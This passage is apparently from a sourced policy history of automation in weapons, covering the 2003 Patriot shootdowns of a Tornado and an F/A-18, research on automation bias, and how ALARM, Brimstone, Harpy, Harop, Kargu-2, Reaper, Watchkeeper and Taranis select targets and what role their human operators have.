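Patriot's history up to this point fits autonomy creep better than the purchase of Phalanx does. The Army fielded a mode it told crews not to use, then used it against one kind of target when time was short, and then came to rely on it. Hawley says the Army chose this course, so it was not wholly involuntary. But he attributes the choice to complacency after a war the Army thought had gone well, and he describes no review of what operators would still be able to do.

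### Tornado ZG710

The RAF lost Tornado ZG710 at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003. British documents often give the date as 22 March because it was 23:48 the previous evening GMT. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

The first failure was probably in the aircraft. Before take-off, ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and it worked. The navigator later checked that the switches were set correctly. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF signal during the mission. They thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and found that some such failures might produce no warning in the cockpit. The crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but could use it only if they knew of a fault.

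The Tornado was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, at the published speed and height. The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would fly. As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

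The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They interrogated the track in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and got no reply. All coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links, not that the weapon was firing by itself.

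The crew had about a minute. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

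The published summary does not give the battery's firing mode, but it attributes the launch to the crew. Bode and Watts quote Scharre's later account, in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. The inquiry regarded the crew as fully trained, though their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. So a person probably approved this attack, but with only a symbol and an unanswered signal as evidence.

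### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, causing no casualties.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but left the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". This added a human decision without changing the software.

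On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. When several Patriot radars operating close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, which *Machine Failing* calls "ghost tracks". The officer directing the engagement at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker switched on near the missile's expected position and found an F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, died instantly. He was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

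Formally, a human had to act before Patriot could fire, and an officer did. But the new safeguard worked only if everyone remembered that "ready" now meant "fire". Under pressure, the officer treated "ready" as an ordinary preparatory order and did not realise that he was deciding whether to fire.

An Army board recommended that he receive a general's reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight. His account carries weight because he led the Army's later study of Patriot crews, but he had also opposed the automatic mode for years and had an interest in being proved right.

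### What the investigators wanted changed

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and crew training, and the Tornado's identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system. Announcing the results, Ivor Caplin, the junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The inquiry made twelve recommendations, and the head of RAF Strike Command added more. Aircraft were to test their IFF with a controller after every take-off, and engineers were to alter the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure set off a cockpit warning.

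Britain could repair its own aircraft and procedures, but Patriot belonged to the US Army. The only published recommendations on Patriot were to send the report to the American investigators and have British liaison officers follow up. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* attributes the inquiry's year-long delay partly to trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use.

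The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and had certainly or probably stopped every one. But the board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, not a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

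A seemingly reliable classifier can still be dangerous when it encounters far more friendly aircraft than missiles. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a radar and a friendly aircraft. If there were two million and the system made one fatal mistake per million, it would attack two friendly aircraft alongside nine real missiles, so 18 per cent of its engagements would be against friendly aircraft. The error rate is invented, but Hawley reports that two of the eleven actual engagements were against friendly aircraft.

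The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown, when it withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in place in 2017, more than a decade later, which counts against autonomy creep. The restrictions carried a risk, because a ballistic missile might arrive before permission did, but Iraq fired no more of them, so that risk was never tested.

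### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

In 2004 the general in charge of the US Army's air defence school asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of work, however conscientious they are.

Watching for something that almost never happens is tiring, and each uneventful day gives the operator more reason to trust the machine. An operator who only watches also loses track of the situation and needs time to understand it before intervening. Over months, operators lose the skills they no longer practise. Simulators help with routine events but are much worse at reproducing the extreme ones the operator is there to handle. Hawley concludes that operators of automated systems often need more training, not less as the Army had assumed,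 because they have to know both how to do the job and how the computer does it.

Experiments support parts of this account. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers several simulated flying tasks to do at once, while an automatic system looked for engine faults and missed some. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the missed faults than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, volunteers noticed faults very well, so the complacency seems to depend on having other tasks to do.

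Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested students on a simulated flight with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Students with the aid missed roughly four in ten of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed hardly any. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid that contradicted their training and the other instruments, which were accurate.

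Following wrong advice is the error that most resembles the Tornado case, but the students had accurate instruments to check, whereas the Patriot crew had no Mode 1 codes and no data link. A more sceptical crew might have waited, which would probably have saved the aircraft, but only by holding fire while what looked like a missile came towards them. For this reason, *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk by much. It puts more blame on procurement, in which the contractor, Raytheon, completed most of the design before anyone tested whether soldiers could do the tasks it left to them. Hawley agrees about procurement but puts more emphasis on expertise, because he thinks that crews with enough of it can learn when to trust a system and when to question it.

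Hawley also reports that a member of the Army's investigating team told him his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The paper was not published until 2005, so readers have to rely largely on his word for the accuracy of the prediction. Its general warnings were already known, though, because he had drawn them from existing research on automation.

### Twenty-eight air defence systems

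Bode and Watts asked whether Patriot was typical. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven were short-range systems such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, eleven were area defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome, and six were built mainly against ballistic missiles. For each system, they used manufacturers' brochures, government publications, think-tank studies and press reports to record upgrades, automated functions and types of target. Where they could, they added the time from detection to firing in automatic mode and the number of targets the system could handle at once. They then examined four sets of accidents: the Vincennes disaster of 1988, the Patriot shootdowns, and the losses of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

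Bode and Watts attribute the change to successive upgrades, which turned operators into passive supervisors with jobs that were "minimal but impossibly complex". Many of the short-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds from detection to firing, too little for a supervisor to assess a target. Bode and Watts argue that armed forces nonetheless came to accept this kind of supervision as human control.

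Public statements about the systems offer the best support for that last claim. In 2014 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, said that a human had to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. That is consistent with its automatic mode only if switching the mode on counts as authorisation. Even Stop Killer Robots suggested in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such defences, but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term, and officials could consider "a warm body" at the controls enough to meet the requirement.

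The evidence that the operator's role narrowed over time is weaker. Phalanx could fire by itself from the beginning, so its operators had little role to lose. A machine can respond in six seconds, but that does not establish how often crews use it that way, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that the rules of engagement are mostly secret. Watts later wrote more cautiously that operators had "on certain occasions appeared" to lose their grasp of the situation.

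The accidents are also all failures, and there is no comparable count of the times when supervision worked. Some of them involved little automation. The crew of the Vincennes misread their displays. The launcher that hit flight 17 was apparently operating without the command vehicle and radar that normally support it. Bode and Watts themselves think the Iranian crew was probably in manual mode, since no computer would have classified an airliner as a cruise missile from the way it flew. These cases show that people make terrible decisions when they have only seconds and little information, which is a problem for manual control too.

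### Speed and repair

Defenders of automation point to the speed of modern threats. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that it left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence. Even Hawley accepts highly automated operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because a crew that insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed. He also regards too little trust in the machine as a danger.

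The argument is strong for ballistic missiles, and the nine engagements in Iraq support it. It does not excuse the loss of the Tornado, whose crew would probably have survived if the battery had been slower to fire. One compromise would be to let Patriot fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else. Like any rule based on target type, it works only if the computer classifies the target correctly. It would not have saved White, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile.

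The reply also holds that the faults were ordinary ones that the Army could repair. The Army did change the software and displays, add another layer of oversight to firing decisions, and teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. It also accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003. The repairs were therefore incomplete, and the most dependable safeguard was the Air Force's refusal to let Patriot units fire on their own authority.

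Between 1984 and 2003, Patriot operators' role shrank from approving shots to stopping them, at least against ballistic missiles. After the accidents, the Air Force restored human approval. Patriot's functions changed little, since it had an automatic mode from the start, and engineers still wrote the target criteria. The intended targets widened from aircraft to include missiles, while automatic firing spread from the small area around a ship to airspace that friendly aircraft were using.

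## Missiles and loitering munitions that find their own targets, 1991 to 2022

Patriot and Phalanx fire at objects coming towards them. Air forces also bought weapons that fly out, search an area and attack targets the aircrew may never have seen. One of these, the British anti-radar missile ALARM, was used in combat in January 1991, the month it entered service.

### Waiting under a parachute

A surface-to-air missile battery needs radar to find aircraft, and an anti-radar missile homes in on the radar's transmissions. The battery's crew can protect themselves by switching the radar off. The American HARM then flattens its path and searches for other signals. If it finds none, it glides into the ground, perhaps far from where the aircrew aimed it. Squadron Leader Andrew's *Suppression of Enemy Air Defences* explains how the Air Launched Anti-Radiation Missile (ALARM) dealt with this problem.

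The RAF issued a requirement for such a weapon in 1977. It wanted to clear a gap in the belt of missile batteries along the border between East and West Germany so that Tornado bombers could get through. German and Italian Tornados later carried equipment that located enemy radars and passed their positions to the HARM. The RAF decided against buying specialist aircraft and knowingly relied on the missile's autonomy to find radars, instead of a sensor on the aircraft.

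Ground crew loaded ALARM with a target's position and the kind of signal to expect, and the navigator could change these in flight. In loiter mode, the missile flew to a point above the target, opened a parachute and came down with its receiver on. If it picked up a strong enough signal, it updated the target's position, cut the parachute away and homed in. Otherwise it came down on the position the crew had loaded.

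That mode required somebody to know roughly where the radar was. ALARM also had a "corridor suppression" mode for when nobody did. Planners set the centre line of a corridor, and one missile flew along it searching for radars while others fanned out on either side. Andrew reports that some 120 ALARMs were fired in 1991. The RAF meant most of them for specific batteries, but crews launched most in corridor mode because they lacked up-to-date positions. Scharre and Horowitz classify a weapon by whether a person has decided on the target, so the same unmodified missile could be an ordinary guided weapon on one sortie and an autonomous one on the next, depending on whether the crew knew where the radar was.

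It is unclear how well ALARM worked. According to Armada International's *When they sounded the ALARM*, crews could launch it to loiter just to make enemy operators keep their radars off, so a missile that hit nothing may still have served its purpose. Andrew thinks that thin evidence and early technical trouble gave ALARM a worse reputation than it deserved, though he served on one of the squadrons that specialised in using it. His best point is that a HARM without a signal could come down far beyond its target, whereas ALARM fell on a point people had chosen. This reduced the danger to people elsewhere, but not to anyone living at a position that intelligence officers had got wrong. The RAF retired ALARM at the end of 2013.

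Israel's Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, does the same job but stays up with an engine instead of a parachute. ALARM could only sink once its parachute opened, so it could not wait for long, whereas the Harpy can search for hours. In that time an enemy battery can drive away and a friendly unit with a similar radar can arrive, and the original Harpy has no video link to show its crew the change.

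A radar signal is a fairly good criterion for a target, since civilians have no use for a missile battery's radar. But the signal identifies only the type of equipment, not its owner, and a radio receiver cannot detect people standing beside the antenna. Tanks are harder to identify because they transmit no signal useful for identifying them and share the roads with other vehicles.

### A missile for massed armour

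British work on a weapon that could find tanks began with feasibility studies in 1982. The government withdrew funding after the Cold War and reinstated the project in 1993, according to the National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2004* (2004). Five companies bid. In July 1996 the minister James Arbuthnot told Parliament that Britain needed the weapon to attack armoured forces at long range, before they met its own troops, while minimising losses of aircraft and aircrew (Hansard, 1996). Two days later the government announced that it would buy Brimstone from GEC Marconi (Hansard), and they signed the contract on 6 November, according to Hansard's *Air-launched Anti-armour Weapon* (1999).

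Arbuthnot's short answer did not mention how the missile would choose between vehicles, but the ministry was not hiding it. The National Audit Office listed ten key requirements for Brimstone, and the second was "Autonomous operation after launch". It explained that an aircraft which can turn away at once is less exposed to enemy fire. The decision had a date, a budget (£814 million at approval) and a stated purpose, as the explanation from military need predicts. But it covered only one missile, and listing the requirement in an audit table did not amount to a debate about how much choice machines should have.

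Brimstone's radar seeker works at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.2 millimetres. The missile is only 180 millimetres wide, so its radar needs a short wavelength to form a narrow beam. A radar beam's spread in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. If the antenna filled the whole width of the missile, the beam would spread by 3.2/180, or about one degree, and would be 18 metres across at one kilometre. An ordinary 10-gigahertz radar of the same size would have a beam nearly 170 metres across at that distance, wide enough to cover a platoon of tanks.

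The radar transmits continuously while sweeping its frequency. An echo returns at the frequency the transmitter was using a moment earlier, and the difference between that and the current frequency gives the distance. A wider sweep gives finer detail, and one of 300 megahertz, for example, can separate reflections half a metre apart. Combined with the narrow beam, this gives a rough picture of how an object reflects radar along its length, and the pattern differs between a tank and a lorry.

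In *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, Squadron Leader Mulholland (2006) showed an American audience how an attack works. The missile needs a target position, a distance at which to start searching, a distance at which to stop, and a point at which to destroy itself. It flies towards the target position by inertial navigation, calculating its location from its own movements. At the start-search distance, its radar begins scanning the ground in strips while the software detects and classifies objects. The missile tracks and hits an object that qualifies as a target, or destroys itself if it finds none.

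Accounts of Brimstone commonly state that its software compares each radar return with stored signatures of armoured vehicles. That is the most likely method for a missile of its age, but official descriptions are vaguer. Mulholland refers to "real time target detection and classification", while CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes recognition algorithms that evaluate radar images inside a pre-programmed "kill box". It is also unclear who sets the box. Mulholland listed manual data entry as a future feature, which suggests that in 2006 planners loaded the search area before take-off and the crew could do little to change it in the air.

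An aircraft could carry twelve missiles, so the designers needed a way to keep them from all hitting the same tank. In a column attack, each missile counts the vehicles it detects and attacks a different one in the line. In an area attack, each searches a different patch, set by its order of release. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, says in The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that the missiles communicate with each other to avoid choosing the same target. Mulholland's briefing makes this doubtful for the original version, since the modes he describes need no communication and he lists a data link among future improvements.

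The RAF fired 22 missiles in its evaluation and 21 hit. Mulholland does not report how often the seeker ignored vehicles it should not attack, which is the harder test of a weapon that picks its own target.

Brimstone entered service in March 2005, three and a half years late. The National Audit Office attributes the delay to several causes, none of which concerned autonomy: late trial aircraft, contract negotiations, a request to match the Tornado's upgrade, and technical faults such as a risk that the missile would fall back into the aircraft that launched it.

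Brimstone replaced the BL755, a cluster bomb that scattered bomblets over an area and could not tell a tank from a tractor. Brimstone's defenders can argue that a person chooses an area with both weapons, and that Brimstone is far more selective about what it hits there. This is a good argument for continuity, but it leaves out what the crew knew about the target, which depended on how the missile was fired. Think Defence, a British defence website, quotes the RAF's description of two firing modes. In direct mode the pilot selects the target with an onboard sight. In indirect mode the crew launches when neither the targets nor their position are visible from the aircraft, and so delegates the choice of an individual vehicle it has never seen. Under the American definition that Watts quotes, the missile would still be semi-autonomous, provided the crew was aiming at a specific group of targets.

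### Afghanistan and the laser

The RAF now had a missile that met its requirement, but it could hardly use it in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had no massed tanks. According to Defense Media Network, a defence magazine's website, a school bus full of children looked much like a pickup truck full of insurgents to the missile's radar. Rules of engagement also required a person to watch the attack until the moment of impact, and a missile that searched by itself could not satisfy them.

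Brimstone's designers had built it to distinguish tanks from other vehicles by shape and size. In Afghanistan the insurgents drove the same vehicles as everyone else, so identifying them depended on knowing who was inside and what they were doing. Neither a better classifier nor a higher-resolution radar would have provided that information.

In June 2008 Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, the head of the RAF, confirmed that the service had secured urgent funding to change the seeker (FlightGlobal, 2008). The aim was to add a person to the loop and so reduce the risk of mistakes and harm to civilians. Engineers fitted a small laser receiver in the missile's nose alongside the radar. This allowed semi-active laser guidance, in which the aircraft's crew or a soldier on the ground points a laser at the target and the missile homes in on the reflected light. Somebody has to pick out the particular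 vehicle and keep the laser on it. They can also move the laser away if a child walks into view, as long as the missile has time to turn.

Brimstone is one of the clearest reversals in the British record. The missile had passed its trials and reached the squadrons, and nobody claimed that it did not work. But commanders' rules kept its autonomous mode out of use until the ministry paid to let a person choose the target again. The usual account of creep, in which each new function becomes the baseline for the next, does not predict this. *Off the Leash* (Burt, 2018), written for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, argues that the ability to "bolt on" new features makes drones well suited to gradually becoming autonomous weapons. Brimstone is a missile, not a drone, but it shows that engineers can add human control to an existing weapon in the same way.

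The change came from the circumstances of one kind of war, and the engineers left the old mode in place. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), a data sheet from the missile's current manufacturer, lists three modes: laser guidance for fixed targets that reflect little radar, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and "fire-and-forget" attacks on several targets at once. In the combined mode, the laser identifies the vehicle and the radar helps to follow it. Another MBDA brochure, *Precision Attack Weapon*, advertises human-in-the-loop capability as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement", but customers with looser rules can use the fire-and-forget mode.

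The laser also made Brimstone useful against more kinds of target. The 1996 requirement named tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns, and MBDA now also lists bunkers and small attack boats. A person could identify targets that the missile's radar could not, so the range of targets expanded as the human role grew.

### Libya and Ukraine

The autonomous mode returned to use on 15 September 2011, when Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones in a radar-guided salvo near Sebha, in the Libyan desert. NATO had located a large group of armoured vehicles there belonging to Colonel Gaddafi's forces. The Ministry of Defence announced the salvo the next day in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, calling it the first use of the technique in action. Until then, crews in Libya and Afghanistan had fired the missiles one at a time with laser guidance.

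Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. The ministry thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged more, since the warhead is small and precise, but damage assessment was continuing. At the hit rate from the RAF's evaluation, 24 missiles would have scored about 23 hits. The number of fires is not a reliable count of hits, because a missile can disable a vehicle without setting it on fire.

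Libya in 2011 was much more like the war Brimstone was designed for. The vehicles were armoured and close together, and people had found them before the launch. Those people chose the group and the place, and the missiles' software matched missiles to vehicles. This was a sensible use of the weapon, and the ministry was open about it. In its announcement, though, the ministry presented the salvo as a technical first and did not say who had authorised a mode that rules of engagement had kept out of use in Afghanistan. Using that mode required only different rules, or a different reading of them, and no new purchase or modification.

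Britain began sending Brimstones to Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian troops fired them from launchers on lorries. Ministers presented this as military aid, and the official record contains very little about how the missiles choose their targets there. According to The Telegraph, experts believe Ukraine received the first variant, which has only the radar seeker. Bronk calls it the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war up to that point, because its operators assign an area and the missile finds and kills vehicles inside it. If this is right, missiles whose guidance had been unacceptable over Afghanistan became useful again once there were columns of tanks to attack, and Ukraine's army would now set the rules for firing them.

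Bronk's description fits the 2006 briefing, but it covers what Brimstone can do, and public evidence does not establish which mode Ukrainian crews used in particular attacks. Brimstone came from a British requirement of the 1990s, long before Ukrainian and Russian companies fitted small drones with image recognition.

### Other reversals

Israel Aerospace Industries followed the Harpy with the Harop, which carries a camera and a two-way link. An operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the dive. Like Brimstone's laser, the link let a person make a choice that had been automatic in the earlier weapon. It also allowed attacks on targets that do not transmit. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020, and in April 2016 one reportedly hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers, a target that a Harpy could not have selected. The company kept selling an updated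 Harpy alongside the Harop, so customers could choose either automatic targeting or a human operator.

The American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was meant to go further than Brimstone. Lockheed Martin designed it as a small jet-powered munition that would search with laser radar, build a three-dimensional image of each object and compare it with the shapes of tanks and missile launchers. The US Air Force never deployed it. The analyst whom Bode and Huelss cite interpreted such cancellations as reluctance to let software make attack decisions. That is plausible, and of the possible motives it would be the strongest evidence against autonomy creep, but each programme also had to compete for money and prove that its sensors worked.

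Fire Shadow, the British loitering munition, is weaker evidence because MBDA intended an operator to watch video from it and select the target, so cancelling it did not return any decision to people. The programme ran trials in Britain and Sweden between 2008 and 2011, but the munition was unreliable. FlightGlobal's *Fresh delay hits UK complex weapons programmes* later reported that the ministry had spent £207 million without deciding how to use it. That need not conflict with the £95 million loss in the ministry's accounts, because the smaller figure is a write-off, not total spending.

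In the two remaining good cases, Brimstone and the Harop, designers returned the choice of target to a person because the autonomous version was of little use against the enemies their customers were fighting. This supports the view that armed forces adopt autonomy according to need. It offers less support for a settled principle that people should choose targets, because Brimstone's radar mode came back for the same reason when the enemy had tanks.

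### What the UN panel wrote about Kargu-2

Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, reported that uncrewed aircraft and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier. The panel said these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Watts quotes this description to Parliament and adds that the manufacturer disputes the claim.

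The passage does not establish that an autonomous weapon attacked anyone. News organisations around the world reported it in May 2021, and many presented it as the first time such a weapon had attacked, or even killed, people. The panel describes how the munitions were programmed, which is a statement about capability. It does not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 selected a target without an operator, or attribute a death to the weapon. The sentence about hunting down troops also covers piloted drones and other loitering munitions, so any of them could have done the damage.

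"Without requiring data connectivity" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a munition that flies to fixed coordinates, one that follows a vehicle an operator marked on a screen before the link broke, or one that searches an area and attacks whatever its software recognises. In the second case, a person has chosen the target and the machine handles the final steering. Only the third would be "find" in the sense that alarmed people. The panel's photographs of wreckage are good evidence that Turkey or someone else had broken the embargo, which was the panel's concern, but they do not show what mode the drone was in.

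None of this proves that an operator approved every attack. Before the controversy, STM advertised Kargu as having both autonomous and manual modes, and as using image processing and machine learning. STM had a reason to exaggerate Kargu's autonomy when selling it to armies, and a reason to play it down when criticised. Kargu-2 may have attacked people in Libya without an operator's approval, but the panel did not show that it did.

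Even if the Kargu-2 did attack autonomously, it was not the first weapon to do so by any consistent standard. ALARMs on corridor missions had searched for radars at unknown locations in 1991, and Brimstones had chosen among vehicles near Sebha in 2011. The new element would have been a weapon that selected retreating soldiers, or their vehicles, using criteria that a program had learned from examples. The argument about "first use" drew attention away from the type of target, which is where the Kargu-2 would differ most from a Harpy.

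### Two dozen loitering munitions

By then many companies were making such weapons. Watts describes a shift from the early anti-radar types to smaller munitions that infantry can carry. His example is the American Switchblade 300, which weighs about 2.5 kilograms, fits in a backpack and flies about 10 kilometres. Britain has ordered an unspecified number. The manufacturer, AeroVironment, advertises software that recognises objects, and says that an operator must approve each strike and can call it off if, for example, a civilian appears. Company officials have also claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission more or less exists already. A software change could therefore remove the need for approval from munitions an army already owns.

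*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), by Bode and Watts, applies the approach of their earlier work on air defences to 24 loitering munitions from different countries. It catalogues which flying and targeting functions each could reportedly perform on its own, and examines how forces used loitering munitions in Libya, in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and in Ukraine. Bode and Watts worry mainly that it is increasingly uncertain how operators control specific targeting decisions, that forces use these munitions against people and in populated areas, and that the effects may be indiscriminate over a wide area.

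The worry about control is the most relevant to autonomy creep, but it has the weakest evidence, because the catalogue has the limits that Watts acknowledges in all such open-source work. The study can support the claim that companies increasingly offer these functions, but not the claim that operators have stopped making the choice. The makers of most current systems say that operators still make it.

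The evidence on targets is better, because attacks leave traces. Loitering munitions were first used against radars and are now used against vehicles, buildings and people. But an operator was watching a screen in most of these newer uses, as with the Harop, so the wider range of targets does not show what is being selected by machines. It may still make attacks without an operator's approval easier to adopt. A force that already uses a munition against infantry, with software that outlines each person for the operator to confirm, would have to change very little to stop requiring confirmation.

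Between 1991 and 2022, weapons took over searching an area and selecting targets within it. The targets they could select widened from radars to armoured vehicles, and whether they also included people in Libya is disputed. Search times ranged from a brief parachute descent to several hours. Human control increased in some cases and decreased in others. Brimstone's laser and the Harop's video link gave people back the choice of target, but Brimstone crews gave up that choice again near Sebha. Engineers still wrote most of the criteria for selecting targets, though the machine learning advertised for the Kargu-2 was an early sign of change.

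## Remotely piloted aircraft and robotic demonstrators, 2001 to 2017

Unlike Brimstone, which could choose a vehicle its crew had never seen, the armed drones of the same years left the choice of target entirely to people. American forces fitted Hellfire missiles to the Predator, until then a surveillance aircraft, and began attacking targets in Afghanistan with it in October 2001. The larger Reaper followed in 2007. A ground crew for each aircraft picked every target from video. Critics expected software to take over the crew's work gradually, which would be a clear example of autonomy creep.

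### What the crews did

The Reaper's autopilot could hold a height and speed and fly from one programmed point to the next. If the satellite link failed, the aircraft followed a stored route until someone regained contact. Its camera could stay fixed on a spot on the ground, or follow a vehicle the sensor operator had marked, while the aircraft circled. An RAF crew at the airfield flew the takeoff and landing by hand over a direct radio link, because the delay on a satellite link is too long for correcting a gust just above a runway. A crew in Nevada or Lincolnshire flew the rest of the mission.

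A pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence specialist searched the video and judged what they saw, and commanders could watch the same pictures. The pilot fired, and the sensor operator kept a laser on the target until the missile hit. Crews often had hours to study a place before attacking it, but they could still misjudge what they saw. Edwards recounts that in February 2010 an American helicopter killed 23 Afghan civilians on information from a Predator crew, and that the US military later disciplined the crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting.

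The RAF began flying Reapers in October 2007 and retired them in the autumn of 2025, after more than 173,000 flight hours. Janes puts the fleet at ten aircraft. The replacement, Protector, is a version of the American MQ-9B, which takes off and lands automatically, according to Militarnyi's *United Kingdom Phases Out MQ-9 Reaper Drone*.

Watchkeeper, the British Army's surveillance drone, carried no weapons but was more automated than the Reaper. The Ministry of Defence ordered 54 in 2005 and meant to use them in Afghanistan. Burt cites claims by the manufacturer, Thales, that Watchkeeper could take off, fly a mission and land by itself, and glide to a pre-programmed emergency site if it lost its control link. Operators still planned the mission, chose what to look at and interpreted the pictures.

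Automatic landing also led to accidents. In October 2014 a Watchkeeper crashed at an airfield in west Wales after its computer wrongly registered a touchdown and pushed the nose down. Investigators found that the crew had switched on an override that removed a safeguard against this error. As with Patriot, the problem arose when a crew had to understand what the computer was doing.

Delays kept Watchkeeper almost entirely out of Afghanistan. It first flew in Britain in 2010 and reached full capability only in 2018 (The Aviationist, *UK Announces Retirement of Watchkeeper UAV, 14 Chinooks, 17 Pumas*, 2024). When the government announced its retirement in November 2024, the fleet had flown close to 4,000 hours, or about 74 hours for each aircraft ordered (Army Technology, 2024). The ministry has since moved the retirement date to March 2027, the UK Defence Journal reports. It has picked the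 Tekever AR5 as the replacement (Janes, 2026).

### Taranis

BAE Systems led the development of Taranis, a stealthy jet about the size of a Hawk trainer, to find out how much more a British drone could do by itself. It first flew, for 15 minutes, on 10 August 2013, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* (2014). By 2016 government and industry had spent just over £200 million on Taranis, a single aircraft not intended for production.

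*Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016), from the aviation news outlet AIN, reports a talk about the trials that three BAE staff gave to engineers. For most of a flight, Taranis followed waypoints as an airliner's autopilot does, 47 of them on its second flight. At one waypoint it switched to an "autonomous" mode and entered a box of airspace, where it chose its own route while its sensor searched for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. During the search, the testers inserted imaginary missile sites to see whether it would steer around them. When something matched the stored criteria, the aircraft sent an image to the mission commander on the ground. It needed the commander's approval before it could plan an attack, carry it out in simulation and assess the damage, and it needed authority again for another attack.

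Lord Drayson, a former procurement minister whom Burt quotes, had said that Taranis would have "almost no need for operator input". The ground station for the trials held eleven people, five of them specialists on systems such as the engine and hydraulics. That staffing is normal for a test programme and doesn't disprove Drayson's forecast about an operational aircraft, but it means that nobody tested Taranis with only a few people in the ground station.

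The attacks in the Taranis trials were simulated. AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* (2014) reports that BAE refused to discuss weapons and that no weapons drop seemed to be planned. FlightGlobal adds that the aircraft detected its target with "representative sensors". So the trials showed that software could run through the whole sequence over an empty Australian range. Neither BAE nor the ministry seems to have published how often the software missed a target or proposed the wrong object, error rates that would matter most in populated areas.

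According to *Taranis*, a BAE Systems leaflet, the mission commander's two jobs were to verify the target and authorise the simulated release. These gave the commander real control, and an image is far better evidence than the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen. But a Reaper crew has usually watched the surroundings for a long time before an attack, whereas this commander saw what the software had selected. Checking a suggested target is a smaller job than finding one, and automation bias does the most harm in this kind of job.

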